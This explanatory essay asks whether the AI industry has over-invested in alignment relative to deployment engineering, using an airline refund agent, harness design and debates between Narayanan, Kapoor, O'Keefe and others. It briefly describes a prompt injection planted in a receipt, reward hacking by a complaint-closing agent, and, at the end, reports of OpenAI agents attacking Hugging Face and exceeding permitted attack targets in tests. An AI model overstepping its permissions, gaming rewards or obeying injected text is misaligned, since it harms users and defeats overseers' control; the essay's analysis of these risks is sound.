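# Has the AI industry over-invested in alignment research relative to infrastructure and deployment engineering?

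## What is being compared, and what would count as over-investment

AI alignment means making an AI model do what its developers and users intend. Deployment engineering means making a model useful and safe in a particular setting by connecting it to a company's records, limiting what it may change, testing it, monitoring it and recovering from its errors. Companies that build or use large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write, and increasingly to operate other software) pay for both. Some critics hold that the industry has put too much into alignment and too little into deployment engineering. Others reply that software built around a weak model is wasted, or that alignment receives too little money for over-investment to be possible. Who is right depends a good deal on what each side counts as alignment and what it wants the money to achieve.

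### An agent that handles refunds

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions over several steps with little supervision. Handling refunds is a common use, and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a refund agent among its examples. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) traces a single request through such an agent at a simulated airline. A customer wants to cancel a basic-economy booking and get a refund, and she warns that she will not take no for an answer. Outside business class, the airline's policy permits a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, with travel insurance, or after the airline has cancelled a flight. She meets none of these conditions. The agent looks up her booking, and the model proposes the cancellation anyway. A few lines of ordinary code compare the proposal with the booking record and block it. The agent then explains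 the rule and refers her to a human supervisor.

The model is the trained network that read the conversation and proposed each step. From here on, its quality means how capable and dependable it is before anyone builds software around it. The harness is that software. In the airline's case it contains the written policy, tools that read records, tools that change them, a ledger that keeps the retrieved records in fixed places, and a gate that checks every proposed change against the ledger. The gate can allow a change, send it back with a reason, or refuse it. It cannot choose a tool or repair a bad request, so progress on the task still depends on the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides any harness's duties into six: what the model observes, the text it has at each step, the control loop, the available actions, stored state, and verification.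 *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) repeats another practitioner's blunter definition, that the harness is everything except the model.

Deployment engineering includes the harness, but also connecting the agent to the real booking system, deciding whose bookings it may open, testing it before launch, keeping logs and deciding when a person must step in. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a pattern in which, if the model tries to cancel an order, the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the action.

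A fault is model-level if it lies in the model's trained behaviour, and system-level if it lies in the software, people or rules around the model. The airline's model made a model-level error when it proposed the cancellation, but the airline would have lost money only if the gate had also been missing. Outcomes are poor evidence of the kind of fault. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident or through effects outside the model, while a misaligned one may cause none. If the booking record had wrongly listed travel insurance, a well-behaved model would also have paid out.

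Two more terms come up whenever people test such agents. A prompt injection is text planted in a web page, file or message that a model mistakes for an instruction, such as a line in an uploaded receipt claiming that a supervisor has already approved the refund. A rerun repeats a test with the same model, harness and tasks to measure how much scores vary by chance, which can be a lot. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61 percent of simulated retail tasks on a single try, but the chance that it would complete the same task on all eight of eight tries was only about 25 percent. Those scores are long out of date, but rerunning still matters because an airline cares whether its agent applies the rule every time.

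### Alignment in the narrow and the wide sense

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. It distinguishes this from control, which means monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary. By these definitions, the airline's gate is control.

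"Intended" can mean several things. Großmann uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things a system could align to: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can conflict. In the refund request, the customer's instruction is to pay, but the airline's intention is to apply its policy. Researchers often do not specify which target they mean. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on socially desirable behaviour in language technology and labelled each paper's alignment target. The most common label was "underspecified".

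Much of the practical work happens in post-training, which follows the first large training run on text and turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. People then compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Some newer methods replace part of the human feedback with that of an AI that follows written principles. For a refund agent, raters might prefer a polite refusal that cites the rule to one that invents an exception.

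All of this is alignment research in the wide sense, because all of it shapes behaviour. In the narrow sense, only safety-motivated research counts, such as work on whether a model conceals what it has done. The gap between the two is large, and it includes training for agents. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes that training in multi-step work and tool use typically aims at capability, not alignment, so teaching a model to call the refund tool counts only in the wide sense. A critic who includes such training and a defender who leaves it out can both read the same company's accounts correctly and report very different shares for alignment.

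### Two meanings of infrastructure

The over-investment claim is usually about software infrastructure rather than computing infrastructure (data centres, chips and power). Software infrastructure means the shared systems that many deployments run on, such as logging, identity and access controls, and isolated environments that limit the damage from an agent's mistakes.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use "infrastructure" in a software sense, for systems and protocols outside an agent that shape its dealings with the world. They expressly exclude cloud computing. Examples include ways to link an agent's actions to a responsible person or company, and rollbacks that undo those actions. An airline whose agent refunded the wrong customer would want both. They draw a comparison with road safety, which can be improved by training drivers or by changing the road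 with traffic lights and roundabouts, and they describe the two approaches as often complementary.

The sums going into data centres therefore do not answer the critics, whose claim is not about computing. A data centre runs both the training that shapes a model's behaviour and the requests of the airline's customers, so its cost does not belong to either side of the comparison. A new data centre also does not give the airline any access controls.

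### Two early statements

Both concerns are older than today's agents. Engineers at Google set out the deployment concern in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They applied to machine learning the idea of technical debt, the extra work that moving quickly in software creates later. They wrote that learning systems were fairly quick and cheap to build but hard and expensive to maintain. At most 5 percent of a mature system's code might be machine learning, with the rest moving data in and out of it, though this figure doesn't measure how much of the system's value comes from the model. They called for live monitoring and for limits on automated actions, with an alert whenever a system reached a limit. A daily cap on refunds would be a modern equivalent. They also thought that a "hard line" between research and engineering could damage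 a system's long-term health, and that a tiny gain in accuracy was rarely worth a massive increase in complexity.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the alignment concern a practical form. It deals with accidents, in which a system designed for some objective does something harmful and unexpected. An imaginary cleaning robot illustrates five problems. It knocks over a vase to work faster (side effects), or switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It cannot ask people about every object it might throw away (scalable oversight), it tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), and it takes office habits onto a factory floor (distributional shift). Similarly, a refund agent rewarded for closing complaints could hack its reward by paying everyone. Amodei and colleagues expected such problems to grow with autonomy,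 since people cannot always correct a system that acts directly on the world. Safety research later took in some engineering concerns. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues that included monitoring and systemic effects under "safety". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the original problems with real deployments to find what the framework had missed.

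### Over-investment as a comparison at the margin

Neither of these early papers presents alignment and engineering as competitors. The two kinds of work compete only where they draw on the same money or people. Suppose an organisation splits a fixed budget between alignment and engineering and wants as much as possible of some result Y. It has over-invested in alignment if moving the last unit of money or labour from alignment to engineering would raise Y.

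Let the result be Y = AᵃEᵇ, where A is spending on alignment, E is spending on engineering, and the positive numbers a and b measure how strongly the result responds to each. One more unit of alignment spending adds roughly aY/A, and one more unit of engineering spending adds roughly bY/E. If a and b are below 1, each gain shrinks as spending on that input grows. The best split of a fixed budget makes the two gains equal, since otherwise moving spending from one to the other would improve the result. Alignment's share of the budget is then a/(a + b).

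If a is 0.02 and b is 0.98, the best share for alignment is 2 percent. An organisation that gives alignment 5 percent is over-investing, because the next unit of budget would add about 2.6 times as much to Y if it went to engineering. If a and b are both 0.5, the best share is 50 percent. An organisation that gives alignment 30 percent is then under-investing, because the next unit would add about 2.3 times as much if it went to alignment. The size of alignment's share is therefore not enough to show whether an organisation has over-invested. We also can't infer much about the size of the loss from the direction of the mistake. The overspending in the first case lowers Y by about 1 percent, while the underspending in the second lowers it by about 8 percent.

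The exponents are invented, and the real ones depend on what Y is. Y could be useful products, fewer present harms, or a lower chance of catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues set out research priorities by area, and the obstacles differ between areas. For agents in the economy, problems with reliability and security hold back adoption, and the priorities include isolated environments, defences against prompt injection, and real-time monitoring. For child safety and image-based abuse, they consider the science comparatively mature, but common standards, adoption, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove are lacking. For loss of control, their first priority is evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, which is much closer to unsolved alignment research. People who agree on all the facts could therefore reasonably want more engineering if they care mainly about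 useful products or present harms, or more alignment research if they care mainly about catastrophe.

The test also assumes a shared budget, and that assumption does not always hold. The laboratory that trains a model and the airline that deploys it have separate budgets, so if the laboratory closes an alignment team, the airline does not gain any engineers. The test works best within one organisation, or for a funder choosing between alignment and engineering. Applying it to the whole industry requires explaining how money and people would move from one to the other.

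### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements when more of one raises the return on the other. The inputs in the formula above are complements because a larger E raises Y, and so raises aY/A, the gain from the next unit of alignment. If either input is zero, so is the result. For example, even a superbly trained model can't issue refunds without a refund tool, and the tool is no use if the model never calls it. The second problem is common. When Uddin and colleagues sorted their agents' failures, about 70 percent were required actions that the agent never took. A gate that only blocks actions can't fix those failures.

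Inputs are substitutes when more of one lowers the return on the other. For example, further training on the airline's cancellation rule is worth less if the gate reliably stops every improper cancellation, and the gate is worth less if the model never proposes one. In the extreme case, where a unit of one input always replaces a fixed amount of the other, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on whichever is cheaper for the same effect.

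Real agents show both relations at once. Osmani describes a model that tended to stop work early as it neared what it treated as its context limit. A later model mostly stopped doing this, so the harness code written to counter it became dead code. Better models also made harder tasks feasible, which required new harness code. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model, but conclude that an agent's quality comes from the interaction of model and harness.

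As Osmani notes, developers now post-train models inside the harnesses that will run them. An hour of this work may improve both the model's behaviour and its use of the refund tools, but in the formula it has to be counted under either A or E, and neither choice is obviously right.

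## The case that alignment has drawn effort away from system design

People who say alignment has taken too much effort are making one of three claims. Some say safety work focuses on the wrong thing, because developers try to make the model itself safe while most harm depends on its surroundings. Some say research on models crowds out research on harnesses. Others say companies would gain by moving money from alignment to deployment engineering. These claims are independent, so someone could believe that safety teams focus on the wrong thing and are also much too small.

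Nearly all the published arguments are about where safety work is directed, and computer scientists, safety engineers and security writers have all made them. Fewer people defend the complaint about harness research. Hardly anyone explicitly makes the claim about total budgets, though it is easy to read it into the other two.

### The phishing email

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to the assumption that a model is safe or unsafe in itself, which people in AI rarely state because it seems obvious. On that assumption, companies invest heavily in red teaming (attacking a model before release to find harmful behaviour), researchers try to repair brittle alignment techniques, and policymakers look for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous. The essay promotes no product. Harvard's Berkman Klein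 Center, where Narayanan was a faculty associate, recommended the essay in March 2024.

Their own argument starts from the claim that whether a piece of text does harm depends on who uses it and what for, so a question about safety makes sense only once someone has specified a setting. Wybitul (2025), at ETH Zurich, makes the same point about the large grey zone between plainly benign and plainly harmful requests, where the same answer can be either. The next step in the argument is that the model usually has no access to the setting. A person who means harm also controls what the model sees, and can leave out anything that would reveal their intent.

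A phishing email might tell someone that a project deadline is close and that she must open an attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor ran small tests and found that language models could write persuasive emails like this, tailored to a particular person from public information. But the text is an ordinary email. The harmful part is the attachment or the linked web page, and the attacker has no reason to show either to the model. A developer who wanted a model never to write phishing emails would have to stop it writing emails at all, including honest marketing. Training it to be more cautious would make it refuse some innocent requests, and it would still grant some malicious ones.

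They apply the same reasoning to biology and disinformation. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, and a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news and add misleading context afterwards. Defences against misuse must therefore lie mainly outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email. Developers can also monitor accounts. An analyst who reviews hundreds of queries from one account, perhaps after an attack, has far more evidence than a model that must judge each query as it arrives.

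Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images of people who had not consented as an exception, a case the model could handle. They withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot tell whether anyone consented. They still thought it worthwhile for a developer to refuse all nudes, but hard to justify refusing all emails. So missing context does not by itself rule out a defence inside the model. Without that context, the model has to refuse everyone who makes that kind of request, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how much legitimate use it blocks.

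Suppose that a share q of the requests for some kind of output is malicious. Let H be the harm prevented by refusing a malicious request, and B the benefit lost by refusing an innocent one. Refusing all such requests is worthwhile if qH is greater than (1 − q)B. If one request in a thousand is malicious, H has to be more than 999 times B. For emails it almost certainly isn't, partly because H counts only the harm that the refusal prevents, and a scammer who is refused can write the email by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor call this additional harm marginal risk, and recommend judging the release of models by it. For help with a pathogen, H might be large enough to justify refusal even if q were tiny. They argue, in effect, that H is small there too, because the information is already on the internet and the difficult steps happen in a laboratory. That judgement was about the models of early 2024,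 and better models could make it wrong without changing the rest of the argument.

The authors' argument is mainly about misuse. They think it also applies in many cases to accidents, reward hacking and prompt injection, but less strongly. They exclude overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they grant that studying models makes sense. They also admit exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. And they say that aligning and red teaming models are not useless. An agent refunding the wrong customer would be an accident, so their argument applies less strongly to it.

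Agents also weaken the premise that the model lacks context. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted red teams to watch for models that could automate a whole attack, from scanning social media profiles to writing the email, taking over the account and hiding the traces. A model that did all of this would have both the email and the stolen account in its context, and it could be trained to stop. An attacker could still divide the work into innocent-looking pieces, but that takes effort and gives up some of the automation.

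### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists him at the Institute for Law & AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor make some important points and some incorrect ones. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the system or the setting in which people use it. In his view, finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and blanket statements that exclude one or the other don't help.

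Much of O'Keefe's argument is compatible with the essay he criticises, since Narayanan and Kapoor name exceptions themselves. The main difference is that they would put defences against misuse outside the model unless there is a special reason not to, while O'Keefe has no such default.

His position looks stronger where defences outside the model are missing. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out that a company running a closed model can add content filters and control who has access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can share and modify the model without oversight, so the developer has to do whatever it can before release. Users may also be able to remove trained refusals, which is a reason to look for sturdier methods inside the model, though there may not be any. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal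 From Alignment* (2026) takes a view close to O'Keefe's. It divides controls into three groups, covering training data, the model's internals, and inputs, outputs and actions after deployment. Each has its own ways of failing when used alone, and the paper recommends combining them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds in a substantial set of cases, though a narrower one than their title implies. Some outputs are equally useful to honest and dishonest people, and refusing everyone would do more harm than good. Training cannot solve the problem of misuse for those outputs, and O'Keefe's reply gives no reason to think otherwise. The title is wrong as a general rule. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions to it for some kinds of content, and it is a poor guide to models that make mistakes nobody asked for.

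### Accidents in which no part fails

Narayanan and Kapoor largely leave accidents to others, and safety engineers have studied them the longest. Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), describes a chemical plant in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and left the controls alone. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

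Every part worked as specified, and more reliable parts would not have prevented the loss. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, concludes that safety is an emergent property, meaning it arises from how parts interact in a given environment. An inspector can work out a valve's reliability, which is how likely it is to meet its specification over time and under given conditions. But Leveson considers it meaningless to call the valve safe without knowing what plant it belongs to.

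Leveson's model of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers begin with constraints, such as a pressure that the reactor must never exceed, and then examine the loops that should enforce them. In each loop a controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on an estimate of the process's current state and updates that estimate from feedback. The loops extend up to managers and regulators. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, years of cost cutting had removed refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. She argues that if one worker's omission had not triggered the 1984 disaster, something else would have.

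The airline's refund agent could have an accident like the one at the reactor. Suppose the airline cancels a flight and a rebooking program moves a passenger to the next one, as its designers intended. The refund agent then finds the cancelled flight in her record, applies the policy correctly and returns her money, so she flies for free. The model followed its instructions and the gate checked the right field. To prevent the error, someone would have had to notice that two programs could act on the same booking. More post-training on the refund policy or stricter enforcement of it would not have helped.

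Roel Dobbe, at Delft University of Technology, has applied these ideas to AI. His chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) interprets seven of Leveson's lessons for AI systems. His brief *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts. In it he argues that people mistake the reliability of models for safety, and that nobody can design safety solely into a model. He also takes up what Leveson called the curse of flexibility. Software frees engineers from physical limits, but those limits had also disciplined their designs. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. If he is right, a better harness around a general-purpose agent won't be enough either, and developers should build narrower systems. He has an academic stake in the argument, since the brief calls for building up his own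 discipline.

However, STAMP fits language models imperfectly. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that software does not fail as a mechanical part does. It causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended when that is unsafe in the surrounding system. A language model that invents a refund policy, or ignores the one it was given, is doing something its developers did not intend, which is much closer to a mechanical failure. Dobbe himself calls reliability "a gaping open issue" because current methods cannot reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Leveson also extends the older view of accidents without discarding it, and component failures still need their own controls. Nothing in STAMP implies that engineers should spend less on a component that often goes wrong.

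There is also little evidence so far that the method works on AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) used STPA, the hazard analysis that goes with STAMP, to look for ways people could lose control of AI. The analysis identified hazards, but in a very simple control system, and the paper warns that no such technique can guarantee finding them all.

### Restatements in 2026

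The software engineer Jeffrey Snover argues in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026) that a model is a component, and that only systems can be safe or unsafe. He wrote the essay after a STAMP workshop at MIT and published it on his own site, and it promotes no product. In one of his examples, a hospital that keeps its only copy of its patient records on a hard disk has an unsafe system, but the same disk could be part of a safe one if the hospital also kept copies in three distant data centres. His other example is an app from a television comedy that decides whether something is a hot dog. If its only possible outputs are "hot dog" and "not hot dog", it doesn't matter how clever the model is. The same model could kill someone if it were used to recommend diagnoses in a rural emergency room without a doctor.

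The hot-dog app is safe because it can do almost nothing. An airline's refund agent could not do its job under such tight restrictions, and the more freedom a task requires, the more the result depends on how the model uses it. Snover himself says engineers need to start with the model and know its flaws as precisely as they know a disk's, with error rates, thresholds and reproducible failures. He calls this the most important unsolved problem in the field. Solving it requires research on models, which overlaps with the evaluation work that many alignment researchers already do.

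The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* (2026) applies a standard from computer security to language models. A 1972 US Air Force study defined the reference monitor, a component that decides whether an action may go ahead. It had to be tamperproof, check every access, and be small enough for people to verify completely. A language model meets none of these conditions. Planted text can override its instructions, the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data, and nobody can audit its billions of parameters. The essay therefore recommends a small policy engine outside the model that checks each proposed action against the permissions for that task, and a log that records who did what, with which data and under which policy.

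The essay is about accountability more than good behaviour. It argues that even a perfectly aligned model could not give an auditor a record of who had used it, on what data and under whose policy. That seems right, and the essay says this is "not an argument against alignment", which it calls necessary. But a monitor checks whether an action is permitted, and many mistakes are permitted actions. If a passenger has two refundable bookings and the agent cancels the wrong one, the monitor will allow the cancellation and the log will accurately record the mistake.

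Some companies sell this kind of layer, although The Next Web's essay names no commercial product. Grith, which sells a security proxy for coding agents, published *Mythos Proves AI Safety Can No Longer Live Inside the Model* in June 2026. Grith says that work on the model still matters, but it treats control over which files, networks and commands the model can reach as a separate task. These controls keep working when a customer changes models, whereas refusal training is specific to one model's weights. This is a fair point, though Grith has a commercial interest in making it.

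Cheng (2026), of Tsinghua University, puts the case more strongly than any of these in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. Cheng compares alignment to education, which reduces crime without eliminating it, and warns that a capable enough model could learn to appear aligned. Countries protect nuclear weapons by isolating them and requiring several people to authorise access, Cheng argues, rather than by giving the guards a good education. Permission controls on a model similarly do not depend on its internal state. This is true for the actions the controls block, but a useful agent must be allowed to take many others, and the safety of those still depends on the model. The nuclear analogy also leaves out that countries choose their guards carefully as well as restricting access.

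### From misplaced effort to misallocated money

None of these authors compares what the industry spends on alignment with what it spends on system design. Snover comes closest, saying that every hour spent debating whether a model is safe enough is an hour not spent on engineering controls. This claim is about attention, and it assumes that the same people would do either job.

Thompson (2025), an independent researcher, argues in *Managing the Stochastic* that coding agents let the model make decisions that ordinary software should make. In his design, a fixed program checks the code the model writes before the work moves on. If the check fails, the program returns the error to the model, which tries again up to a set limit. He tested this on three coding tasks with 13 small models, of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Among models that had already shown they could follow instructions, success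 rates rose by up to 66 percentage points, using 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computing. Thompson takes the results to suggest that good architecture can substitute for a larger model, but they don't show that work on models has displaced work on harnesses. Zhang and colleagues come closer to that claim by arguing that research incentives favour models, and the paper counts by Strauss and colleagues are also relevant to it.

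An essay on AI risk governance from the Knight First Amendment Institute comes closest to the claim about budgets. It calls many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, though it aims to structure the debate rather than settle it. It urges governments and companies to invest in the infrastructure and research needed to evaluate AI together with the people and organisations around it, but it doesn't say that the money should come from alignment.

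A critic who claims over-investment first has to show that alignment and system design share a budget. Defences against misuse are often paid for separately. Email providers, for example, pay for email scanners. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society, so their recommendation to move defences there would also change who pays for them. A shared budget is more plausible inside a company that both trains models and builds products on them, where some engineers could do either job.

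The critic also needs evidence that the next dollar would achieve more if spent on engineering. Such a company could test this by spending equal sums on further post-training and on a better harness, then comparing the results on the same tasks, with enough reruns to tell a gain from chance. Thompson measured only what the harness added. He did not spend a matching amount on training his models, and his reported cost covers computing but not the labour of writing the checks. The phishing argument applies only where a model cannot distinguish honest requests from dishonest ones. In that case, more spending on refusal training achieves very little, and a decent email scanner is a better use of the money. Whether it is worth paying to train a refund agent to cancel the right booking depends on how often the agent gets it wrong and how many of those errors a gate could catch.

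## The case that a good enough model has to come first

There are two arguments for putting the model ahead of the engineering around it. The first is that better models make elaborate software around them unnecessary, so work on these harnesses soon loses its value. The second is that alignment is part of what makes a model good, so a company that cuts its alignment budget to pay for harnesses will be building them around a worse model. A person can accept either argument without the other. The first would be just as strong if models improved only by getting bigger and nobody did alignment research.

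### The bitter lesson

The first argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay that predates today's agents. Sutton found the same pattern repeated across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to them. Later the program stops improving, and the breakthrough comes from people using general methods that get better with more computation, which Sutton identifies as search and learning.

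His explanation is that the price of computation falls exponentially but hardly changes within a single research project, so researchers plan as if they will never have more of it. If that were true, adding human knowledge would be nearly the only way to improve a program, but it is a poor choice over a slightly longer period, as computation gets cheaper. In chess, the methods that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest that the US defence agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

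Sutton was writing about research methods, but his argument also applies fairly easily to harnesses. A harness often contains somebody's theory of how to do a task. The code may make the model write a plan before it acts, have a second copy criticise every answer, or send easy questions to a cheaper model. If the pattern holds, each of these will help for a while and then hinder the model.

Harness code that is useful only for a while may still be worth writing, though. Suppose a piece of it costs $60,000 to write and saves a company $10,000 a month, so that it pays for itself in six months. If a new model makes it redundant after four, the company has lost $20,000. But if a coding agent cuts the cost of writing it to $20,000, it pays for itself in two months and is worth writing even if it lasts only four. Better models shorten the useful life of harness code but also make it cheaper to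 write, and which effect is larger will vary from case to case.

The argument also applies only to code that replaces the model's own reasoning. The airline's refund tool gives the model access to the booking system, which no amount of computation would provide. The airline chose its 24-hour cancellation rule, so the model can't deduce it and has to be given it. Even the successes Sutton cites kept some human design. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, because an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

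### Thin and thick harnesses

By 2026, people who build agents were having this argument about their own work. Latent.Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026), an article in a newsletter for AI engineers, calls the two camps "Big Model" and "Big Harness". It compares their argument to an old question in finance about how much of a trader's $3 million in profits comes from her skill, and how much from the position and institution she trades from.

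It puts Boris Cherny and Cat Wu, who develop the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, in the first camp and quotes them from an earlier podcast. Cherny called Claude Code "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model" and said everything special about the product was in the model. His team rewrote the program from scratch every three or four weeks, and it became simpler over time. Wu said the simplicity was deliberate.

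Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the clearest example of harness code losing its value. Before reasoning models existed, engineers imitated reasoning with systems that called GPT-4o or similar models many times. Then OpenAI trained models that reasoned by themselves. Brown said engineers could simply give these models the question, and that the extra structure in many ways made results worse. He expected much of the software people were building around reasoning models to lose its value too, along with routers that choose which model handles a request.

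Another Latent.Space article dates the turning point to the end of 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. On that account, models could then do more than existing harnesses allowed. Claude Code, released in February 2025, let the model use more of its abilities by giving it a command line and access to files. Its developers designed it for the abilities they expected the next model to have.

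Jerry Liu, who co-founded the agent-software company LlamaIndex, takes the opposite view that "The Model Harness is Everything". He thinks the biggest barrier to getting value from AI is the user's own ability to give the model the right context and design the right workflow, especially with general-purpose tools. Osmani recommends that whenever an agent makes a mistake, its developers engineer a solution that stops it from ever making that mistake again. A team that followed this advice strictly would keep adding code to its harness, whereas Cherny's team threw its code away every month.

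The article points out that everyone in this debate has something to sell. Model companies want customers to believe that the value is in the model, and harness companies want them to believe it is in the harness. The article concludes that harness engineering "has real value", and then invites readers to a conference with a session on the subject. One of its reasons is that Cursor, which sells a coding agent, had reached a valuation of $50 billion, but what investors thought the company was worth is weak evidence about how much its harness improves a model. The article also cites measurements of harness effects, and their results are mixed.

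Brown and Liu are mostly talking about different software, so both could be right. Brown's example is code that made up for poor reasoning. Liu means the work of telling a model about a particular company and its procedures, which a model doesn't learn by becoming smarter. Claude Code's developers kept controls but replaced human approval of every change with permission rules, so that the model could act more freely within limits. An airline that took Cherny's advice could delete the prompts that walk its refund agent through each decision but would still need the gate.

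This first argument also supports alignment research less than it may appear to. Someone who took Sutton literally would spend an extra dollar on computation rather than on a better harness or a cleverer way to align the model. To defend alignment research, its supporters need to show that it helped make the models better.

### How human feedback turned GPT-3 into an assistant

The best historical evidence for that is InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its large 2020 model, to predict the next word of internet text. A model trained this way may answer a question, but it may also continue with more questions, as web pages often do. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked on OpenAI's alignment team, called this objective misaligned because predicting a web page is different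 from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

They hired 40 contractors and trained the model in the three steps now usual in post-training. The first used about 13,000 prompts with example answers. The second used the contractors' rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, which predicts their preferences. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probability of a contractor preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A lead of one point therefore means that contractors should prefer the answer about 73 percent of the time. The third step, reinforcement learning against those scores, used about 31,000 prompts.

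The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answer about 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

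Ouyang and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a better prompt, with examples that showed it how to follow instructions. This is a rudimentary form of harness engineering, because it changes the model's input but not the model itself. The prompt reduced how often the contractors chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 from 85 percent to 71 percent, but they still clearly preferred the model with the extra training.

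For the largest model, alignment took less than 2 percent as much computation as the original training of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues measured computation in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day. The first step of alignment took 4.9 units and the reinforcement learning took 60, while the original training had taken 3,640. If a company could get that much improvement for 2 percent more computation, few other uses of the money would have made as much sense.

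Those figures are no guide to what alignment costs today. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, write software and operate tools, which takes much more computation than teaching them to answer politely. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that post-training for its V3.2 model of December 2025 cost more than 10 percent as much as pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's flagship model in September 2026, lists reinforcement learning and alignment alongside pretraining as areas of major investment. OpenAI's safety overview for the same model describes alignment work at stages ranging from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. But much of the growth in post-training counts as alignment only in the wide sense. OpenAI used this kind of training to produce the reasoning models in Brown's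 example, but built them mainly to be more capable.

The experiment also has limits. The contractors judged single answers to requests from OpenAI's customers, nearly half of which were for generating text. Contractors may prefer an incorrect answer, and an assistant that writes better answers won't necessarily be a dependable agent. However, contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

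Alignment training also lowered the model's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing some of the original pretraining into the third step. Alignment improved the model overall, but a researcher still has to measure whether a particular method helps or harms a particular use. For example, training could make the airline's agent more polite but worse at reading booking records.

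### The model that OpenAI held back

The case from 2026 concerns OpenAI's Astra models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and advertised its alignment as a reason to buy it. In July, the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

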